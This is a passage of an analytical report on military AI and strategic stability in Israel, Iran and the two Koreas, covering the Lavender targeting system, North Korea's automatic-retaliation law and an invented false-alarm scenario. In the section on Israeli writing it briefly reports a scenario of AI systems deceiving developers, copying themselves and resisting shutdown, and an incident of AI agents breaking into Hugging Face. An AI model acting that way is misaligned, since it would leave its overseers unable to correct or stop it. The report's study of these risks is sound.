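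The defence ministry's announcements seem to contradict that. Bohbot (2026), in *Fighting Israel's Wars with Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the ministry set up an AI and Autonomy Directorate in December 2024, and that its head says it has enlisted dozens of start-ups to turn algorithms quickly into tools for soldiers. In the full headline of *This is the First Robotics War*, the Israel Ministry of Defense claims that tens of thousands of autonomous systems are in the field. Both accounts are good arguments for a larger budget, and both may be right, because an army can own many such machines and still plan badly for them.

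The civilian plans have become more modest. According to FDD's *Israel's New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, the cabinet approved a national programme in June 2026 that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said was meant to make Israel "an AI superpower, just as we did with cyber". But Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* criticises the programme, the fourth since 2019, for ignoring the supercomputer, an independent language model and the country's electricity shortage. A draft strategy for the technology industry, Israel Innovation Authority's *Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026), describes AI as a "strategic risk" to Israel's position in the industry.

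### An advantage that runs on American computers

Israel's lead also depends on foreign suppliers. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, had stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. A month later Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services that a unit of the defence ministry was using, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. This was the kind of sudden cut-off by an American supplier that India's officials fear, although it was narrow and did not stop the war in Gaza.

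The 2026 war with Iran produced a related dispute in the United States. Hadas Lorber describes it in INSS's *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, published three weeks after the war began. She cites American media reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse intelligence, identify targets and simulate courses of action. Anthropic refused to lift all its restrictions because it considered AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and objected to mass surveillance of civilians. The Pentagon threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk".

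Lorber concludes that Israel should build AI into its chain of command, as the Americans are doing, and cooperate with them more closely. She does not address how Israel would get American models on its own terms. If the Pentagon has to threaten an American company to do this, as in her example, Israel would have much less leverage.

Sobelman and Genkin offer a partial answer. They suggest that American companies and local partners build data centres inside Israel, so that Israeli technicians could keep them running if the foreign partner withdrew. This would protect access to the machines, but not to new chips or new versions of a model. In Israel Ministry of Defense's *The global chip war is another critical front*, an official says Israel needs "technological autonomy and superiority" and describes a programme to make more components at home. INSS has also asked whether Israel should develop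 its own "blue-and-white ChatGPT", in INSS's *Does Israel Need a National Language Model?*

Erez Askal, the reserve brigadier general who heads the National AI Directorate, is gloomier. He told a conference in October 2026 that most states would lose their sovereignty to the AI giants within five years (Halperin, 2026, *In five years, most countries will lose their sovereignty to the AI giants*). In June he had warned that some countries would have to rely on technology "developed by others" (JNS, *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*). His concern resembles the Indian fear of losing sovereignty to foreign companies.

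### Lavender, from data to strike

The best-known case in the targeting debate is Lavender, software that helped the Israeli army identify people in Gaza as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The army disputes much of what they said.

| Stage | What the officers described | What the army replied |
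|---|---|---|
| Data | Mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million people | The software cross-references existing intelligence sources |
| Output | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad | It is a database, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
| Human review | About 20 seconds for a target, mostly to check that he was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently and check it against the legal definitions |
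| Strike | Often on the family home, with 15 or 20 civilian deaths permitted for a junior militant in the first weeks | Officers assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target |

Lavender learned what known militants had in common and then looked for other people with similar characteristics. Abraham's examples include sharing a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Militants change phones to avoid detection, but in a war people also lose phones, borrow them and move house.

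Officers chose the score above which someone counted as a target, and when they lowered this threshold the list grew, reaching about 37,000 names at its longest. The officers said the software sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who had merely acquired a militant's old phone.

According to the officers, the army checked a sample of names early in the war, found that about 90% were correct, and then allowed staff to use the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A check that short could catch a woman whom the software had listed as a man, but it could hardly catch a man misidentified because of his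 phone.

The army's reply only partly contradicts this account. Both sides say that software collects intelligence on suspected militants and that people approve the strikes, but they disagree about how much checking those people did. Records of how long analysts spent on each file and how many names they rejected could settle much of the argument, but only the army holds them. Its reply mostly describes what its directives require, rather than what officers did in October 2023.

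By the officers' account, Lavender is a clear case of delegation of force decisions, not loss of control. Commanders caused the harm by accepting a known error rate and by the rules they set on how many bystanders a strike could kill. More accurate software would have reduced the number of mistaken targets but would not have changed those rules.

### Targets in real time, and who answers for them

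D.B.D. and Bar, writing two years after Abraham, want the army to produce targets faster. They describe the current process as slow and laborious, with many skilled analysts searching images and other intelligence for evidence. AI could generate targets in real time by linking a chain of events and comparing it with past data. In a footnote, they explain that such targets are usually buildings or infrastructure sites that enemy forces appear to be occupying at that moment.

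They do not mention Lavender, and their account of painstaking human research is hard to reconcile with Abraham's. They may be describing different targets, since Lavender listed people, or they may be following the army's official position that analysts do the real work.

Their most serious warnings, also in the footnotes, are that AI can give different answers to the same input, that it sometimes invents things, and that nobody can fully explain how it reached a particular result. They write that remote monitoring or a human in the loop partly solves these problems for now, but that this may change. A system with these faults that produces targets in real time would need more careful review than a slow one, but would leave less time for it.

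In another footnote, D.B.D. and Bar say they would like AI agents to play Israel's enemies in war games and challenge fixed assumptions of the kind that misled its leaders before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But if the army trains the agents on its own picture of the enemy, they will behave as the army expects. Commanders might then trust their old assumptions more because the agents appeared to confirm them.

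D.B.D. and Bar borrow the car industry's scale of six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, to address legal responsibility. They say the person in the car is legally responsible for an accident up to level 2. From level 3, they say, the machine is driving, and responsibility moves to the people who made, programmed and supervised it. They propose a similar standard for every military process, so that it is always clear who is legally responsible.

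This would be better than having no rule, but Lavender illustrates a weakness. A system that only recommends targets would sit low on the scale because an officer formally approves each one. The officer would be legally responsible even if the software had in effect made the decision and the commander had allowed 20 seconds to check it. Road accidents are also easy to notice, whereas an army that bombs the wrong house may never learn of its mistake, so nobody may investigate it.

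Israeli officers have reason to care about legal exposure. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza, although the case centres on the denial of food and other essentials, not AI. Lorber expects that international law, rules of engagement and systems of accountability will have to adjust as AI influences decisions about force. She also wants Israel, which uses military AI more than most countries, to help write the international standards for it while keeping its operational edge.

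### Israeli writing on loss of control

INSS addressed artificial general intelligence early, in a short chapter of Antebi's Hebrew memorandum *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2020). She reports that experts disagree about whether it is possible. She also describes a dangerous race, led by the United States and China, in which governments are more likely to neglect safety because each expects the winner to gain a large advantage. The dangers she names include misuse by a small group and the "problem of control" over the system itself, which some people fear would act without limits. She gives the control problem half a sentence and compares it to the plots of science-fiction films.

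Her point about the race still holds, but the later security writing does not build on it. The INSS papers by Sobelman and Genkin (November 2025) and by Lorber (March 2026) are about how Israel should compete. The March 2026 army journal article discusses unpredictable output, but only as something for supervisors to manage. None of the three discusses a system that evades its operators. These are open publications by five authors, so they show little about what intelligence officers discuss in classified work.

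Officials do talk about AI agents, usually as weapons. In January 2026, Yossi Karadi, head of the National Cyber Directorate, told Israel and other countries to prepare for a war between offensive and defensive AI agents, according to All Israel News' *Israeli cyber chief sounds alarm on AI-fueled cyber warfare threat* (2026). Six months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face in an offensive campaign that no enemy had ordered.

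After that incident the Israeli press took loss of control much more seriously. In August, *The great nightmare of the AI age is starting to come true* (Shahaf, 2026) presented the views of Irregular, an Israeli-founded company that tests the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The article's headline includes the warning that "we are approaching a dangerous point". Some Israelis know a great deal about how frontier models misbehave, but they work for a private company whose main clients are American. This may help to explain why so little of their knowledge appears in Israeli defence writing.

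*AI doesn't need to think like a human to wipe out humanity*, a September 2026 commentary in Zman Israel, describes a scenario in which AI systems deceive their developers, copy themselves and resist being switched off. They would do this to complete the task they had been given, without consciousness or a survival instinct. Vivek Chadha's Brahmastra essay in India did not include this explanation.

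The same week, Shwartz Altshuler (2026), who leads a programme on digital democracy at the Israel Democracy Institute, discussed a warning by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice and the AI Race*. Pachocki warned that AI systems would soon be smarter than people in important fields, including AI development. Her title refers to the apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. She also shares some of the establishment's concern about competition. In JNS's *Israel playing catch up in AI after two years of war*, she called AI and quantum computing "critical national interests", so she evidently considers wanting access to a technology compatible with fearing it.

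Others worry that people will rely too much on AI. Kempinski (2026), in *Israeli AI expert shatters scariest doomsday scenarios*, reports that Uzi Haddad of the Jerusalem College of Technology worries less about machines turning on humanity than about users becoming too dependent to think for themselves. Hochman (2026), in *AI may not take over the world*, expects people to give up their judgement one decision at a time because AI keeps giving them better-looking answers. Neither is discussing the army, but Hochman's description closely fits an intelligence officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name.

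Israelis also take part in the international debate on AI risk. Amit Ashkenazi, a former legal adviser to the National Cyber Directorate, contributed to the International AI Safety Report on behalf of a law centre at Tel Aviv University, according to Shamgar Center's *The 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). The historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed superintelligence at the World Economic Forum in Davos with the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known critics of superintelligence, according to Yudilevich's *Where Is AI Going?*. Harari has a large audience, but nothing suggests that he influences how the Israeli army buys software.

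### What nuclear ambiguity leaves out

Israel has refused to acknowledge its nuclear weapons since the 1960s, a policy known as nuclear ambiguity. Officials say only that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" them to the Middle East. A military censor can block publications that would harm national security. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper details of the Dimona nuclear site in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Israeli authors usually avoid these restrictions by attributing everything to foreign sources. That works for history and broad strategy, but it is much less useful for technical questions, such as which software handles radar data before it reaches the prime minister.

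Lorber wants AI throughout the chain of command, in intelligence processing and in planning for several fronts at once. An Indian analyst proposing this would have to say whether it included the nuclear command, a question Patil and Rawat did consider for India. Lorber doesn't address the question, and an Israeli author could not easily do so, so readers cannot tell whether she thinks nuclear weapons should be an exception.

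Early warning raises the same problem. Israeli experts openly discuss how radars and software detect Iranian missiles, because the army needs a warning to intercept them and send people to shelters. The false alarms they discuss would waste some expensive interceptors and send people to shelters needlessly. But the same warning might one day inform a decision about nuclear retaliation, where a false alarm could do far more harm. Israelis can hardly debate that possibility in public, so outside experts have less chance to find faults in the system.

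Israel's nuclear ambiguity also prevents it from reassuring other states with a promise that people will always decide on the use of its nuclear weapons, because that would imply it has some. It could instead promise human control over all decisions with strategic consequences, without naming a weapon. Its suggestion to the UN that senior officials oversee the most serious uses of AI comes fairly close to this. Such a vague promise would probably not reassure Iranian planners much.

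International institutions supply some of the missing discussion. In February 2025 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a Hebrew edition of *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Regional Security* (Bin Nasser, 2025), a study that connects AI with threat perceptions and a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The European Union paid for it. Israelis can therefore read about the subject in Hebrew even if no Israeli institution raises it.

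### AI in the hands of Iran's enemies

In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the leading figure in Iran's past nuclear weapons work, on a road east of Tehran. Ali Fadavi, then deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards, soon said that no gunmen had been at the scene. He said a satellite-controlled machine gun on a pickup truck used AI to zoom in on Fakhrizadeh's face and fired 13 shots without hitting his wife, who was centimetres away.

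The *New York Times* later reported a smaller role for AI. In its account, a sniper in another country fired the gun by remote control, and AI corrected the aim for the delay in the satellite link and the movement of the truck and car. Fadavi's account made the Guards, who were responsible for protecting Fakhrizadeh, look better, because losing him to an intelligent machine sounds less like a failure than losing him to agents who had been able to park a truck on his route.

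The June 2025 war made the danger much more widespread. Israel killed many of Iran's senior commanders and several nuclear scientists on the first day. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI helped sift the data used to select people and sites as targets. The *New York Times* reported that Israel also tracked bodyguards' phones to a secret Supreme National Security Council meeting that Iran's president was attending, and bombed it.

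The Iranian authorities reacted mainly by trying to cut off the data. They forbade officials and their bodyguards to use devices connected to public networks. State television urged people to delete WhatsApp, claiming that it sent their information to Israel, which the company denied. Limiting the data was a sensible precaution. Intelligence services tracked phones long before modern AI, but they needed staff to read the results. Software that can search the records of millions of people makes it worthwhile to track a bodyguard's or driver's phone.

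### A technology that others control

Iranian leaders also expect foreigners to withhold AI from them. In August 2024 Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, told the new cabinet that using AI was not enough and that Iran had to master its deeper layers. He warned that otherwise other powers would create an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, and Iran would need permission to go beyond a certain point.

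The agency has almost the opposite image in Western writing on AI safety, where it is a popular model for controlling dangerous systems. Many Iranians associate it with intrusive inspections and, since June 2025, with bombed nuclear sites. Even a well-designed proposal for AI inspections would therefore start at a disadvantage in Tehran. Khamenei's objection was about who would hold the power to refuse, and he did not address whether any AI system might be too dangerous for everyone.

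American sanctions restrict Iran's access to advanced chips, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there. In March 2025 the government unveiled a prototype national AI platform that relied on open-source software. Officials stressed that it would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet. Sanctions are less effective against models than against chips, because anyone can download the weights of an open model, but Iran is short of the hardware to run the best open models on a large scale. Its complaint to the UN about an "AI divide" was therefore partly about sanctions.

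Iranian commanders also present AI as a deterrent. When the navy received the Abu Mahdi cruise missile in 2023, officials said that AI helped to plan its route. Outsiders cannot easily test such claims, and the route planning may not use anything a specialist would call AI. A weapon can deter without being sophisticated if the enemy fears it, but whatever AI Iran had did not deter Israel and the United States from attacking in 2025 and again in 2026.

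The clergy has shown more interest in AI as an assistant. Mohammad Ghotbi, who runs a technology centre in Qom, the home of Iran's main seminaries, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that AI could help a senior cleric issue a religious ruling in five hours instead of 50 days, but that robots could not replace the clerics. This sets a fairly strict limit on what clerics can delegate to AI, but it assumes that the AI will obey them.

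Neither Ghotbi nor Khamenei was talking about a machine that its own operators could not stop, and the intelligent gun Fadavi described did what its owners wanted. These few public remarks, made between 2020 and 2024, are poor evidence of what scholars at the Guards' universities or in the seminaries write in Persian, so it is unclear whether anyone there takes loss of control seriously. The remarks also predate the 2026 war, so they cannot show what Iranian officers concluded about AI from it.

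### Faster targeting against an enemy in hiding

Israeli authors have concluded from the recent wars that Israel should make decisions faster. D.B.D. and Bar want Israel to act fast enough to keep the enemy constantly confused, and to cut the links enemy forces use to coordinate. Lorber also sees an advantage in shortening the path from sensor to commander.

In 2025, Iranian leaders gave up their phones as a precaution, which made them harder to find but also slower to consult. The Revolutionary Guards have prepared since the 2000s for provincial commanders to fight on if they lose contact with Tehran. Better Israeli targeting gives Iran a stronger reason to rely on this arrangement, since it has to let others act without its leaders if it expects to lose them on the first day of a war.

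Confusion of this kind may be useful against Hamas. It would be much more dangerous if Iran built nuclear weapons, as some of its politicians now openly discuss doing. Iranian leaders who feared that AI-assisted targeting would find and kill them within hours might authorize local commanders to launch them. Those commanders might have no reliable information about the war and no working communications with the capital. Israel's use of AI could weaken human control over Iranian weapons even if Iran used no AI.

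## North and South Korea: automated retaliation, drones and AI safety policy

North Korea has the nuclear weapons that Iran lacks, and Kim Jong Un has to plan for enemies who might try to kill him early in a war. Since 2022, North Korean law has required a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. South Korea plans to destroy the North's launchers and command posts before the North can fire, and hopes AI will help it do so faster. South Korea also has a general law on AI and a government institute whose concerns include loss of control over AI. The technology ministry oversees both, and they have little influence over the armed forces.

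### What Kim wants from AI

Outsiders learn North Korea's views on AI mainly from the state news agency KCNA, which reports Kim Jong Un's remarks at weapons tests. In March 2025 he watched tests of suicide drones that KCNA said were equipped with AI, and called for unmanned equipment and AI to be "top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to Sobhan's *Kim Jong Un oversees tests of AI suicide drones* (2025). Six months later he watched a test of a Kumsong-series attack drone and ordered greater use of AI in drones, according to The Financial Express' *North Korea's Kim oversees drone test, orders AI development* (2025).

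KCNA's pictures from the September test show the drone taking off and destroying a target, but not whether software found the target or a person steered the drone into it. The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the test as a "hazard" because such weapons could plausibly cause harm (OECD, *North Korea Tests AI-Enabled Attack Drones, Orders Rapid AI Development*, 2025). The monitor relies on news reports, so its label isn't evidence of what the software can do.

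Kim told the ruling party's congress in February 2026 to apply AI and space technology to national defence. On 29 October he opened an exhibition called "Unmanned Aviation Technology Development-2026" (Reddy, 2026, *Kim Jong Un calls for ‘absolute superiority’ in drones*). In his speech there, he called superiority in drones "an indispensable option" given how warfare is changing, Xinhua reports in *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026). He also urged North Korean scientists to produce major results in defence AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report of the speech.

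In these reported remarks, Kim presents AI only as something to acquire. He mentions no danger from it, not even from his enemies' AI, a danger Iranian officials discuss readily. He may worry in private, but a leader who wants his engineers to hurry has little reason to warn them in public, and nobody in North Korea can publish a warning without his approval.

### Published research and stolen expertise

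North Korean scientists have worked on machine learning since the 1990s, mostly for civilian purposes such as forecasting air pollution and drought. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a survey from 38 North, a website run by the Stimson Center in Washington, covers this work along with a state AI institute founded in 2013 and mobile phones with face and voice recognition. One North Korean study on nuclear power generation, not weapons, used a genetic algorithm (a search method that imitates evolution) to arrange fuel rods safely in a reactor.

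A 2022 paper in the North Korean journal *Information Science* has a clearer military use. Ri Jong Hyok and Hwang Chol Hyon used reinforcement learning to train an agent for a battle game. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize its score. This agent earned points for winning, for the share of its shells that hit the enemy, and for how much of the battle it survived.

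Under these rules, an agent could raise its hit rate by firing only at easy targets and its survival time by hiding, so its behaviour would depend heavily on how much weight victory carries. None of the three measures rewards an agent for holding fire when its commander tells it to. That is unremarkable in a game but would matter a great deal if the program controlled a real gun. 38 North infers from the artillery shells that the simulation was meant to represent small battles, and calls it embryonic.

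Sanctions make advanced chips hard for North Korea to obtain, but they do less to stop it from acquiring knowledge. A researcher could take a foreign model that recognises objects from the air and retrain it on pictures of military vehicles, which needs far less data and computing power than training a new model. Someone with the same name as the 2022 paper's lead author published with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) notes that a 2016 UN Security Council resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea.

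There is much more evidence about North Korean hackers and fraudsters. In January 2024 South Korea's National Intelligence Service said that the North's hackers had used generative AI to look for targets but apparently had not yet used it in attacks, according to Lincoln Daily News' *North Korea's AI development raises concerns, report says*. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes hackers who use AI to write malicious code and convincing emails.

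It also describes North Koreans who use AI to get remote jobs with foreign companies under false names. One of them copied the live subtitles of a job interview into a language model and used its answers to technical questions. About 20 other companies, all hiring for AI development, showed interest in him the same day. Such workers earn money for the state, and some steal their employers' technology. AI companies therefore have to worry about whom they hire as well as what their models do.

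The same study predicts that North Korea will experiment with "AI-based command structures for strategic forces", which would include nuclear weapons. It offers no evidence that such a system exists. The evidence that North Korea might automate nuclear command comes from other sources, mainly one clause in a law.

### "Automatically and immediately"

North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces policy on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five situations in which the law allows nuclear use. One is an actual or imminent attack, nuclear or conventional, on the leadership or the nuclear command.

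Article 3 of North Korea's nuclear law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under an "operation plan decided in advance", if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

The clause does not mention AI or any other machine. In Korean as in English, "automatically" can describe a device that needs no operator or something that happens as a matter of course, as when a contract renews automatically. A plan decided in advance could be a computer program or a set of sealed written orders. British prime ministers, for example, write letters by hand telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

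Outside analysts disagree about who or what would give the order. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks the wording may mean that a senior official would take over if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. In that case a person would still decide, though probably with little time and poor information.

Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state-funded institute in Seoul, thinks reading delegation into the clause goes too far. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, he compares the clause with Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built to retaliate after an attack on its leaders. Perimeter would launch a rocket carrying a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, and the transmitter would order the surviving missiles to fire. Lee thinks North Korea will probably try to build a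 similar system in the long term, if its technology allows.

Lee Sangkyu describes Perimeter as fully automatic, but Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, said that, as a last step, duty officers in a deep bunker had to send the order. Soviet engineers built the system in the 1980s with sensors, radios and fairly simple logic. North Korea would not need AI for automated retaliation, even on the reading that gives machines the largest role.

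Some writers connect the two anyway. Asia Times quotes Michiru Nishida, an arms control adviser at Japan's foreign ministry, who thinks North Korea ultimately wants a "dead hand", a system that retaliates after the country's leaders are dead. The article presents AI as a way to build one. AI might combine seismic, radar and communications data to help such a system judge whether an attack had happened. But North Korea has few good sources of such data. Lee Sangkyu calls its early warning weak, and the airborne radar it unveiled in 2025 is a small addition. An AI system with poor data might classify a power cut as an attack with high confidence.

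The clause may also be mostly a threat. The Arms Control Association reads it as an attempt to deter a "decapitation strike", an attack meant to kill the leadership, by warning that nuclear retaliation would follow anyway. According to 19FortyFive, an American defence website, the message also applies to cyberattacks that cut Kim off from his forces. A government can publish such a threat without building anything, and North Korea gains from keeping its enemies unsure.

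### The constitution of 2026

Under Article 89 of North Korea's new constitution, Kim commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority" to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. South Korea's government released a copy of the constitution in May 2026, and North Korea put the text online in November, according to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026).

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) regards this as North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. It suggests that Kim wants his forces to be able to retaliate if he dies or loses contact with launchers hidden in remote areas. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly likely that nothing has changed, because such arrangements have most likely existed for years and were already in the 2022 law. Lee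 Sangkyu interpreted that law the opposite way.

Article 89 makes Panda's interpretation somewhat more likely, because an organisation that receives authority consists of people. Those people could still install a machine, though, and a constitution would be unlikely to describe its technical details. DW reports that the new text gives Kim "exclusive authority" over nuclear use, which is still compatible with delegation if only Kim can decide to share his power.

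A column by Gordon Chang, reposted on QOSHE as *Russia can launch nukes without humans* (2026), presents the automatic strike as an amendment made in March 2026, but the text it quotes is almost word for word the 2022 clause. The new part of the constitution only permits Kim to delegate.

North Korea's newer weapons increase the pressure to delegate launch authority. Robert Kelly, who teaches international relations at Pusan National University in South Korea, points to the 50 launchers for 600-millimetre rockets that North Korea displayed in February 2026. The rockets are battlefield weapons that can carry nuclear warheads. If fighting cut the front off from Pyongyang, commanders could use them only if they already had the authority. Han Yong-sup, in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), estimates that North Korea could make material for 7 to 18 more nuclear weapons each year. Spreading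 more warheads among mobile units would make it harder for one man to control them all.

If Kim lets officers launch nuclear weapons, they could disobey or threaten him. A machine would avoid that risk, so a dictator who distrusts his generals might find automation more attractive than an elected leader would. Western writers on AI usually assume that a government would keep people in charge of nuclear weapons because it trusts them more than machines, but Kim might not trust his officers more than a machine.

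### South Korea's shrinking army

South Korea's armed forces want AI partly because they are short of soldiers. Their numbers fell by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in July 2025, according to figures that the lawmaker Choo Mi-ae obtained from the defence ministry. North Korea has more than a million troops. South Korea's birth rate is among the lowest in the world, so the gap will probably widen.

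In response, the ministry's 2023 reform plan, Defence Innovation 4.0, proposes crewed and uncrewed units that fight together. Remote-controlled machines would gradually give way to semi-autonomous and then autonomous ones. In September 2025, President Lee Jae Myung wrote that 50 soldiers with AI combat robots, autonomous drones and precision missiles could cope with thousands of enemies.

A shortage of people makes AI attractive to an army but also harder to supervise, because fewer analysts are available to check what a program recommends. The army will be tempted to skip the check, and automation bias will make that feel safe. South Korea's diplomats, at least, know about the problem, since the country's answer to the UN listed automation bias and poorly trained personnel among the risks of military AI.

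North Korean drones are another reason for urgency. In December 2022 five of them crossed the border, and one reached the edge of the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. The South Korean military fired about 100 rounds but brought none down. Software that spots small drones and aims guns at them would help, and its main risk, shooting at a bird or a friendly aircraft, is fairly limited.

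South Korean intelligence experts worry more about the North's hackers. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that in mid-2024 Seoul and its allies were trying to work out what else North Korea might use AI for, especially in its armed forces. North Korea and Russia had just signed a treaty promising cooperation in science and technology, including AI.

In February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading technical university, opened an AI research centre with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from other countries announced a boycott because they feared the centre would develop autonomous weapons. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not work on weapons without meaningful human control. The centre was also to study systems that help commanders make decisions. The promise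 concerned handing control to machines, so this work can continue as long as an officer formally approves the result.

### Minutes to decide, and an ally to consult

A North Korean missile can reach Seoul within minutes. South Korea has a three-part plan to counter this threat. The first part, "Kill Chain", is a conventional strike on the North's nuclear sites and command system if South Korea suspects an imminent attack (Lincoln Daily News, *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*). Missile defence would intercept any missiles the North still launched. The last part, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, would hit North Korea's leadership and main military facilities after an attack.

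Kill Chain depends on speed. South Korea has to notice a launcher, decide that its crew is about to fire, choose a weapon and hit the launcher before it moves. South Korea finished launching five military reconnaissance satellites of its own in November 2025, and they produce more pictures than analysts can study in the time available. AI could shorten each step, but deciding whether a crew is about to fire requires judging what the enemy intends, which a picture seldom shows.

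South Korean experts largely agree about the threat. IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022), from the research institute of South Korea's diplomatic academy, concludes that the 2022 law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first in a conventional war. Lee Sangkyu thinks the law limits what South Korea and the United States can do, because any military response they make might now provoke a nuclear one. He recommends stronger conventional forces and firmer American guarantees. Han wants a larger South Korean role in the alliance's nuclear planning, new technology and more diplomacy.

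South Korea's dependence on the United States also affects its use of military AI. It relies on American satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch, and an American general would command the two countries' combined forces in a war. Lee Jae Myung's government wants to take over that command by 2030. If an American system warned of an imminent attack and a South Korean one did not, officers from both countries would have to decide within minutes which to trust, without being able to examine how the other country's software had produced its result. The delay could be dangerous in a real attack, but it might also be the two countries' best protection against acting on a false alarm.

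### A false alarm, step by step

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how software that works well could contribute to a nuclear strike that nobody wanted.

In a hypothetical case, North Korea drives a missile launcher out of a tunnel. This is usually an exercise. South Korean software analyzes images of the launcher and flags it if the crew seems to be preparing to fire. The software catches 99 of every 100 real preparations and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 exercises.

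In a quiet period, perhaps one outing in 1,000 is a real preparation. The software will almost certainly flag that one, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 exercises, so only about 5% of alarms are correct. In a severe crisis, perhaps one outing in 20 is real. Out of 1,000 outings, the software then flags about 50 real preparations and 19 exercises, so about 72% of alarms are correct. The table compares this with software that produces a tenth as many false alarms.

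| Chance that an alarm is right | 2 false alarms per 100 exercises | 0.2 false alarms per 100 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet period: 1 outing in 1,000 is real | 5% | 33% |
| Crisis: 1 outing in 20 is real | 72% | 96% |

The table partly supports South Korea's argument at the UN that better analysis would reduce miscalculation, because the better software is wrong far less often. But a commander who hears that a system is "99% accurate" may think each alarm is 99% likely to be real, when the true figure in a crisis could be 72%. If that figure were 96%, officers might stop checking alarms altogether, even though about one in 27 would still be false.

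Suppose that the alarm is false and the crisis is severe:

1. South Korean commanders have a few minutes. They approve a conventional strike on the launcher and on the command post that directs it.
2. North Korean officers see explosions and lose contact with the command post. Their early warning is too weak to tell them whether this is one limited strike or the start of an attempt to kill Kim. Either way, an attack has endangered the command system, which is the condition in the 2022 law.
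3. Other North Korean units leave their shelters and prepare to fire. The South's software flags them, correctly this time.
4. South Korean commanders take the new alarms as proof that the first one was right, and order more strikes.

The outcome depends on which reading of the North Korean law is correct. If a senior official takes over, they could wait, call someone, or notice that Pyongyang is unharmed. A system like Perimeter might also delay a launch if its designers required several signs of attack, such as nuclear explosions. A local commander with authority to fire and no working radio might be the most dangerous of the three.

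The danger in this sequence comes from two rules that each allow a strike against an "imminent" attack, and from how little time both sides have to find out whether one is coming. No one lost control of the AI. The software made a type of error that its designers had already measured, and people approved every South Korean strike.

A South Korean officer could reasonably object that no president would start a war over one alarm, because commanders would compare it with intercepted signals, human sources and American data. These checks would sharply reduce the error, but only if the sources are independent. If one program combines all of them, or if analysts interpret an ambiguous radio message in the light of the software's alarm, four sources may provide little more evidence than one.

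Kill Chain could also increase the danger before anyone fires. If North Korea believes that AI can find its launchers, it has reason to move them more often, scatter them and let more officers decide when to use them. The extra movement would cause more false alarms. Kim has cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation is getting worse, though he has other reasons to expand his arsenal and might do so even without Kill Chain.

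### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, treats AI as a matter for industry and consumers. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it came into force on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the AI industry, administers the act.

The Act does not mention loss of control by name. Its closest provision covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold set by government decree that only the largest frontier models reach. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A developer could reasonably count evading human operators among those risks, but the Act leaves the choice of risks fairly open.

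It is more specific about "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Examples include systems for medical care, hiring, loans and drinking water. Companies that supply these systems must arrange for people to supervise them, which India's guidelines also recommend.

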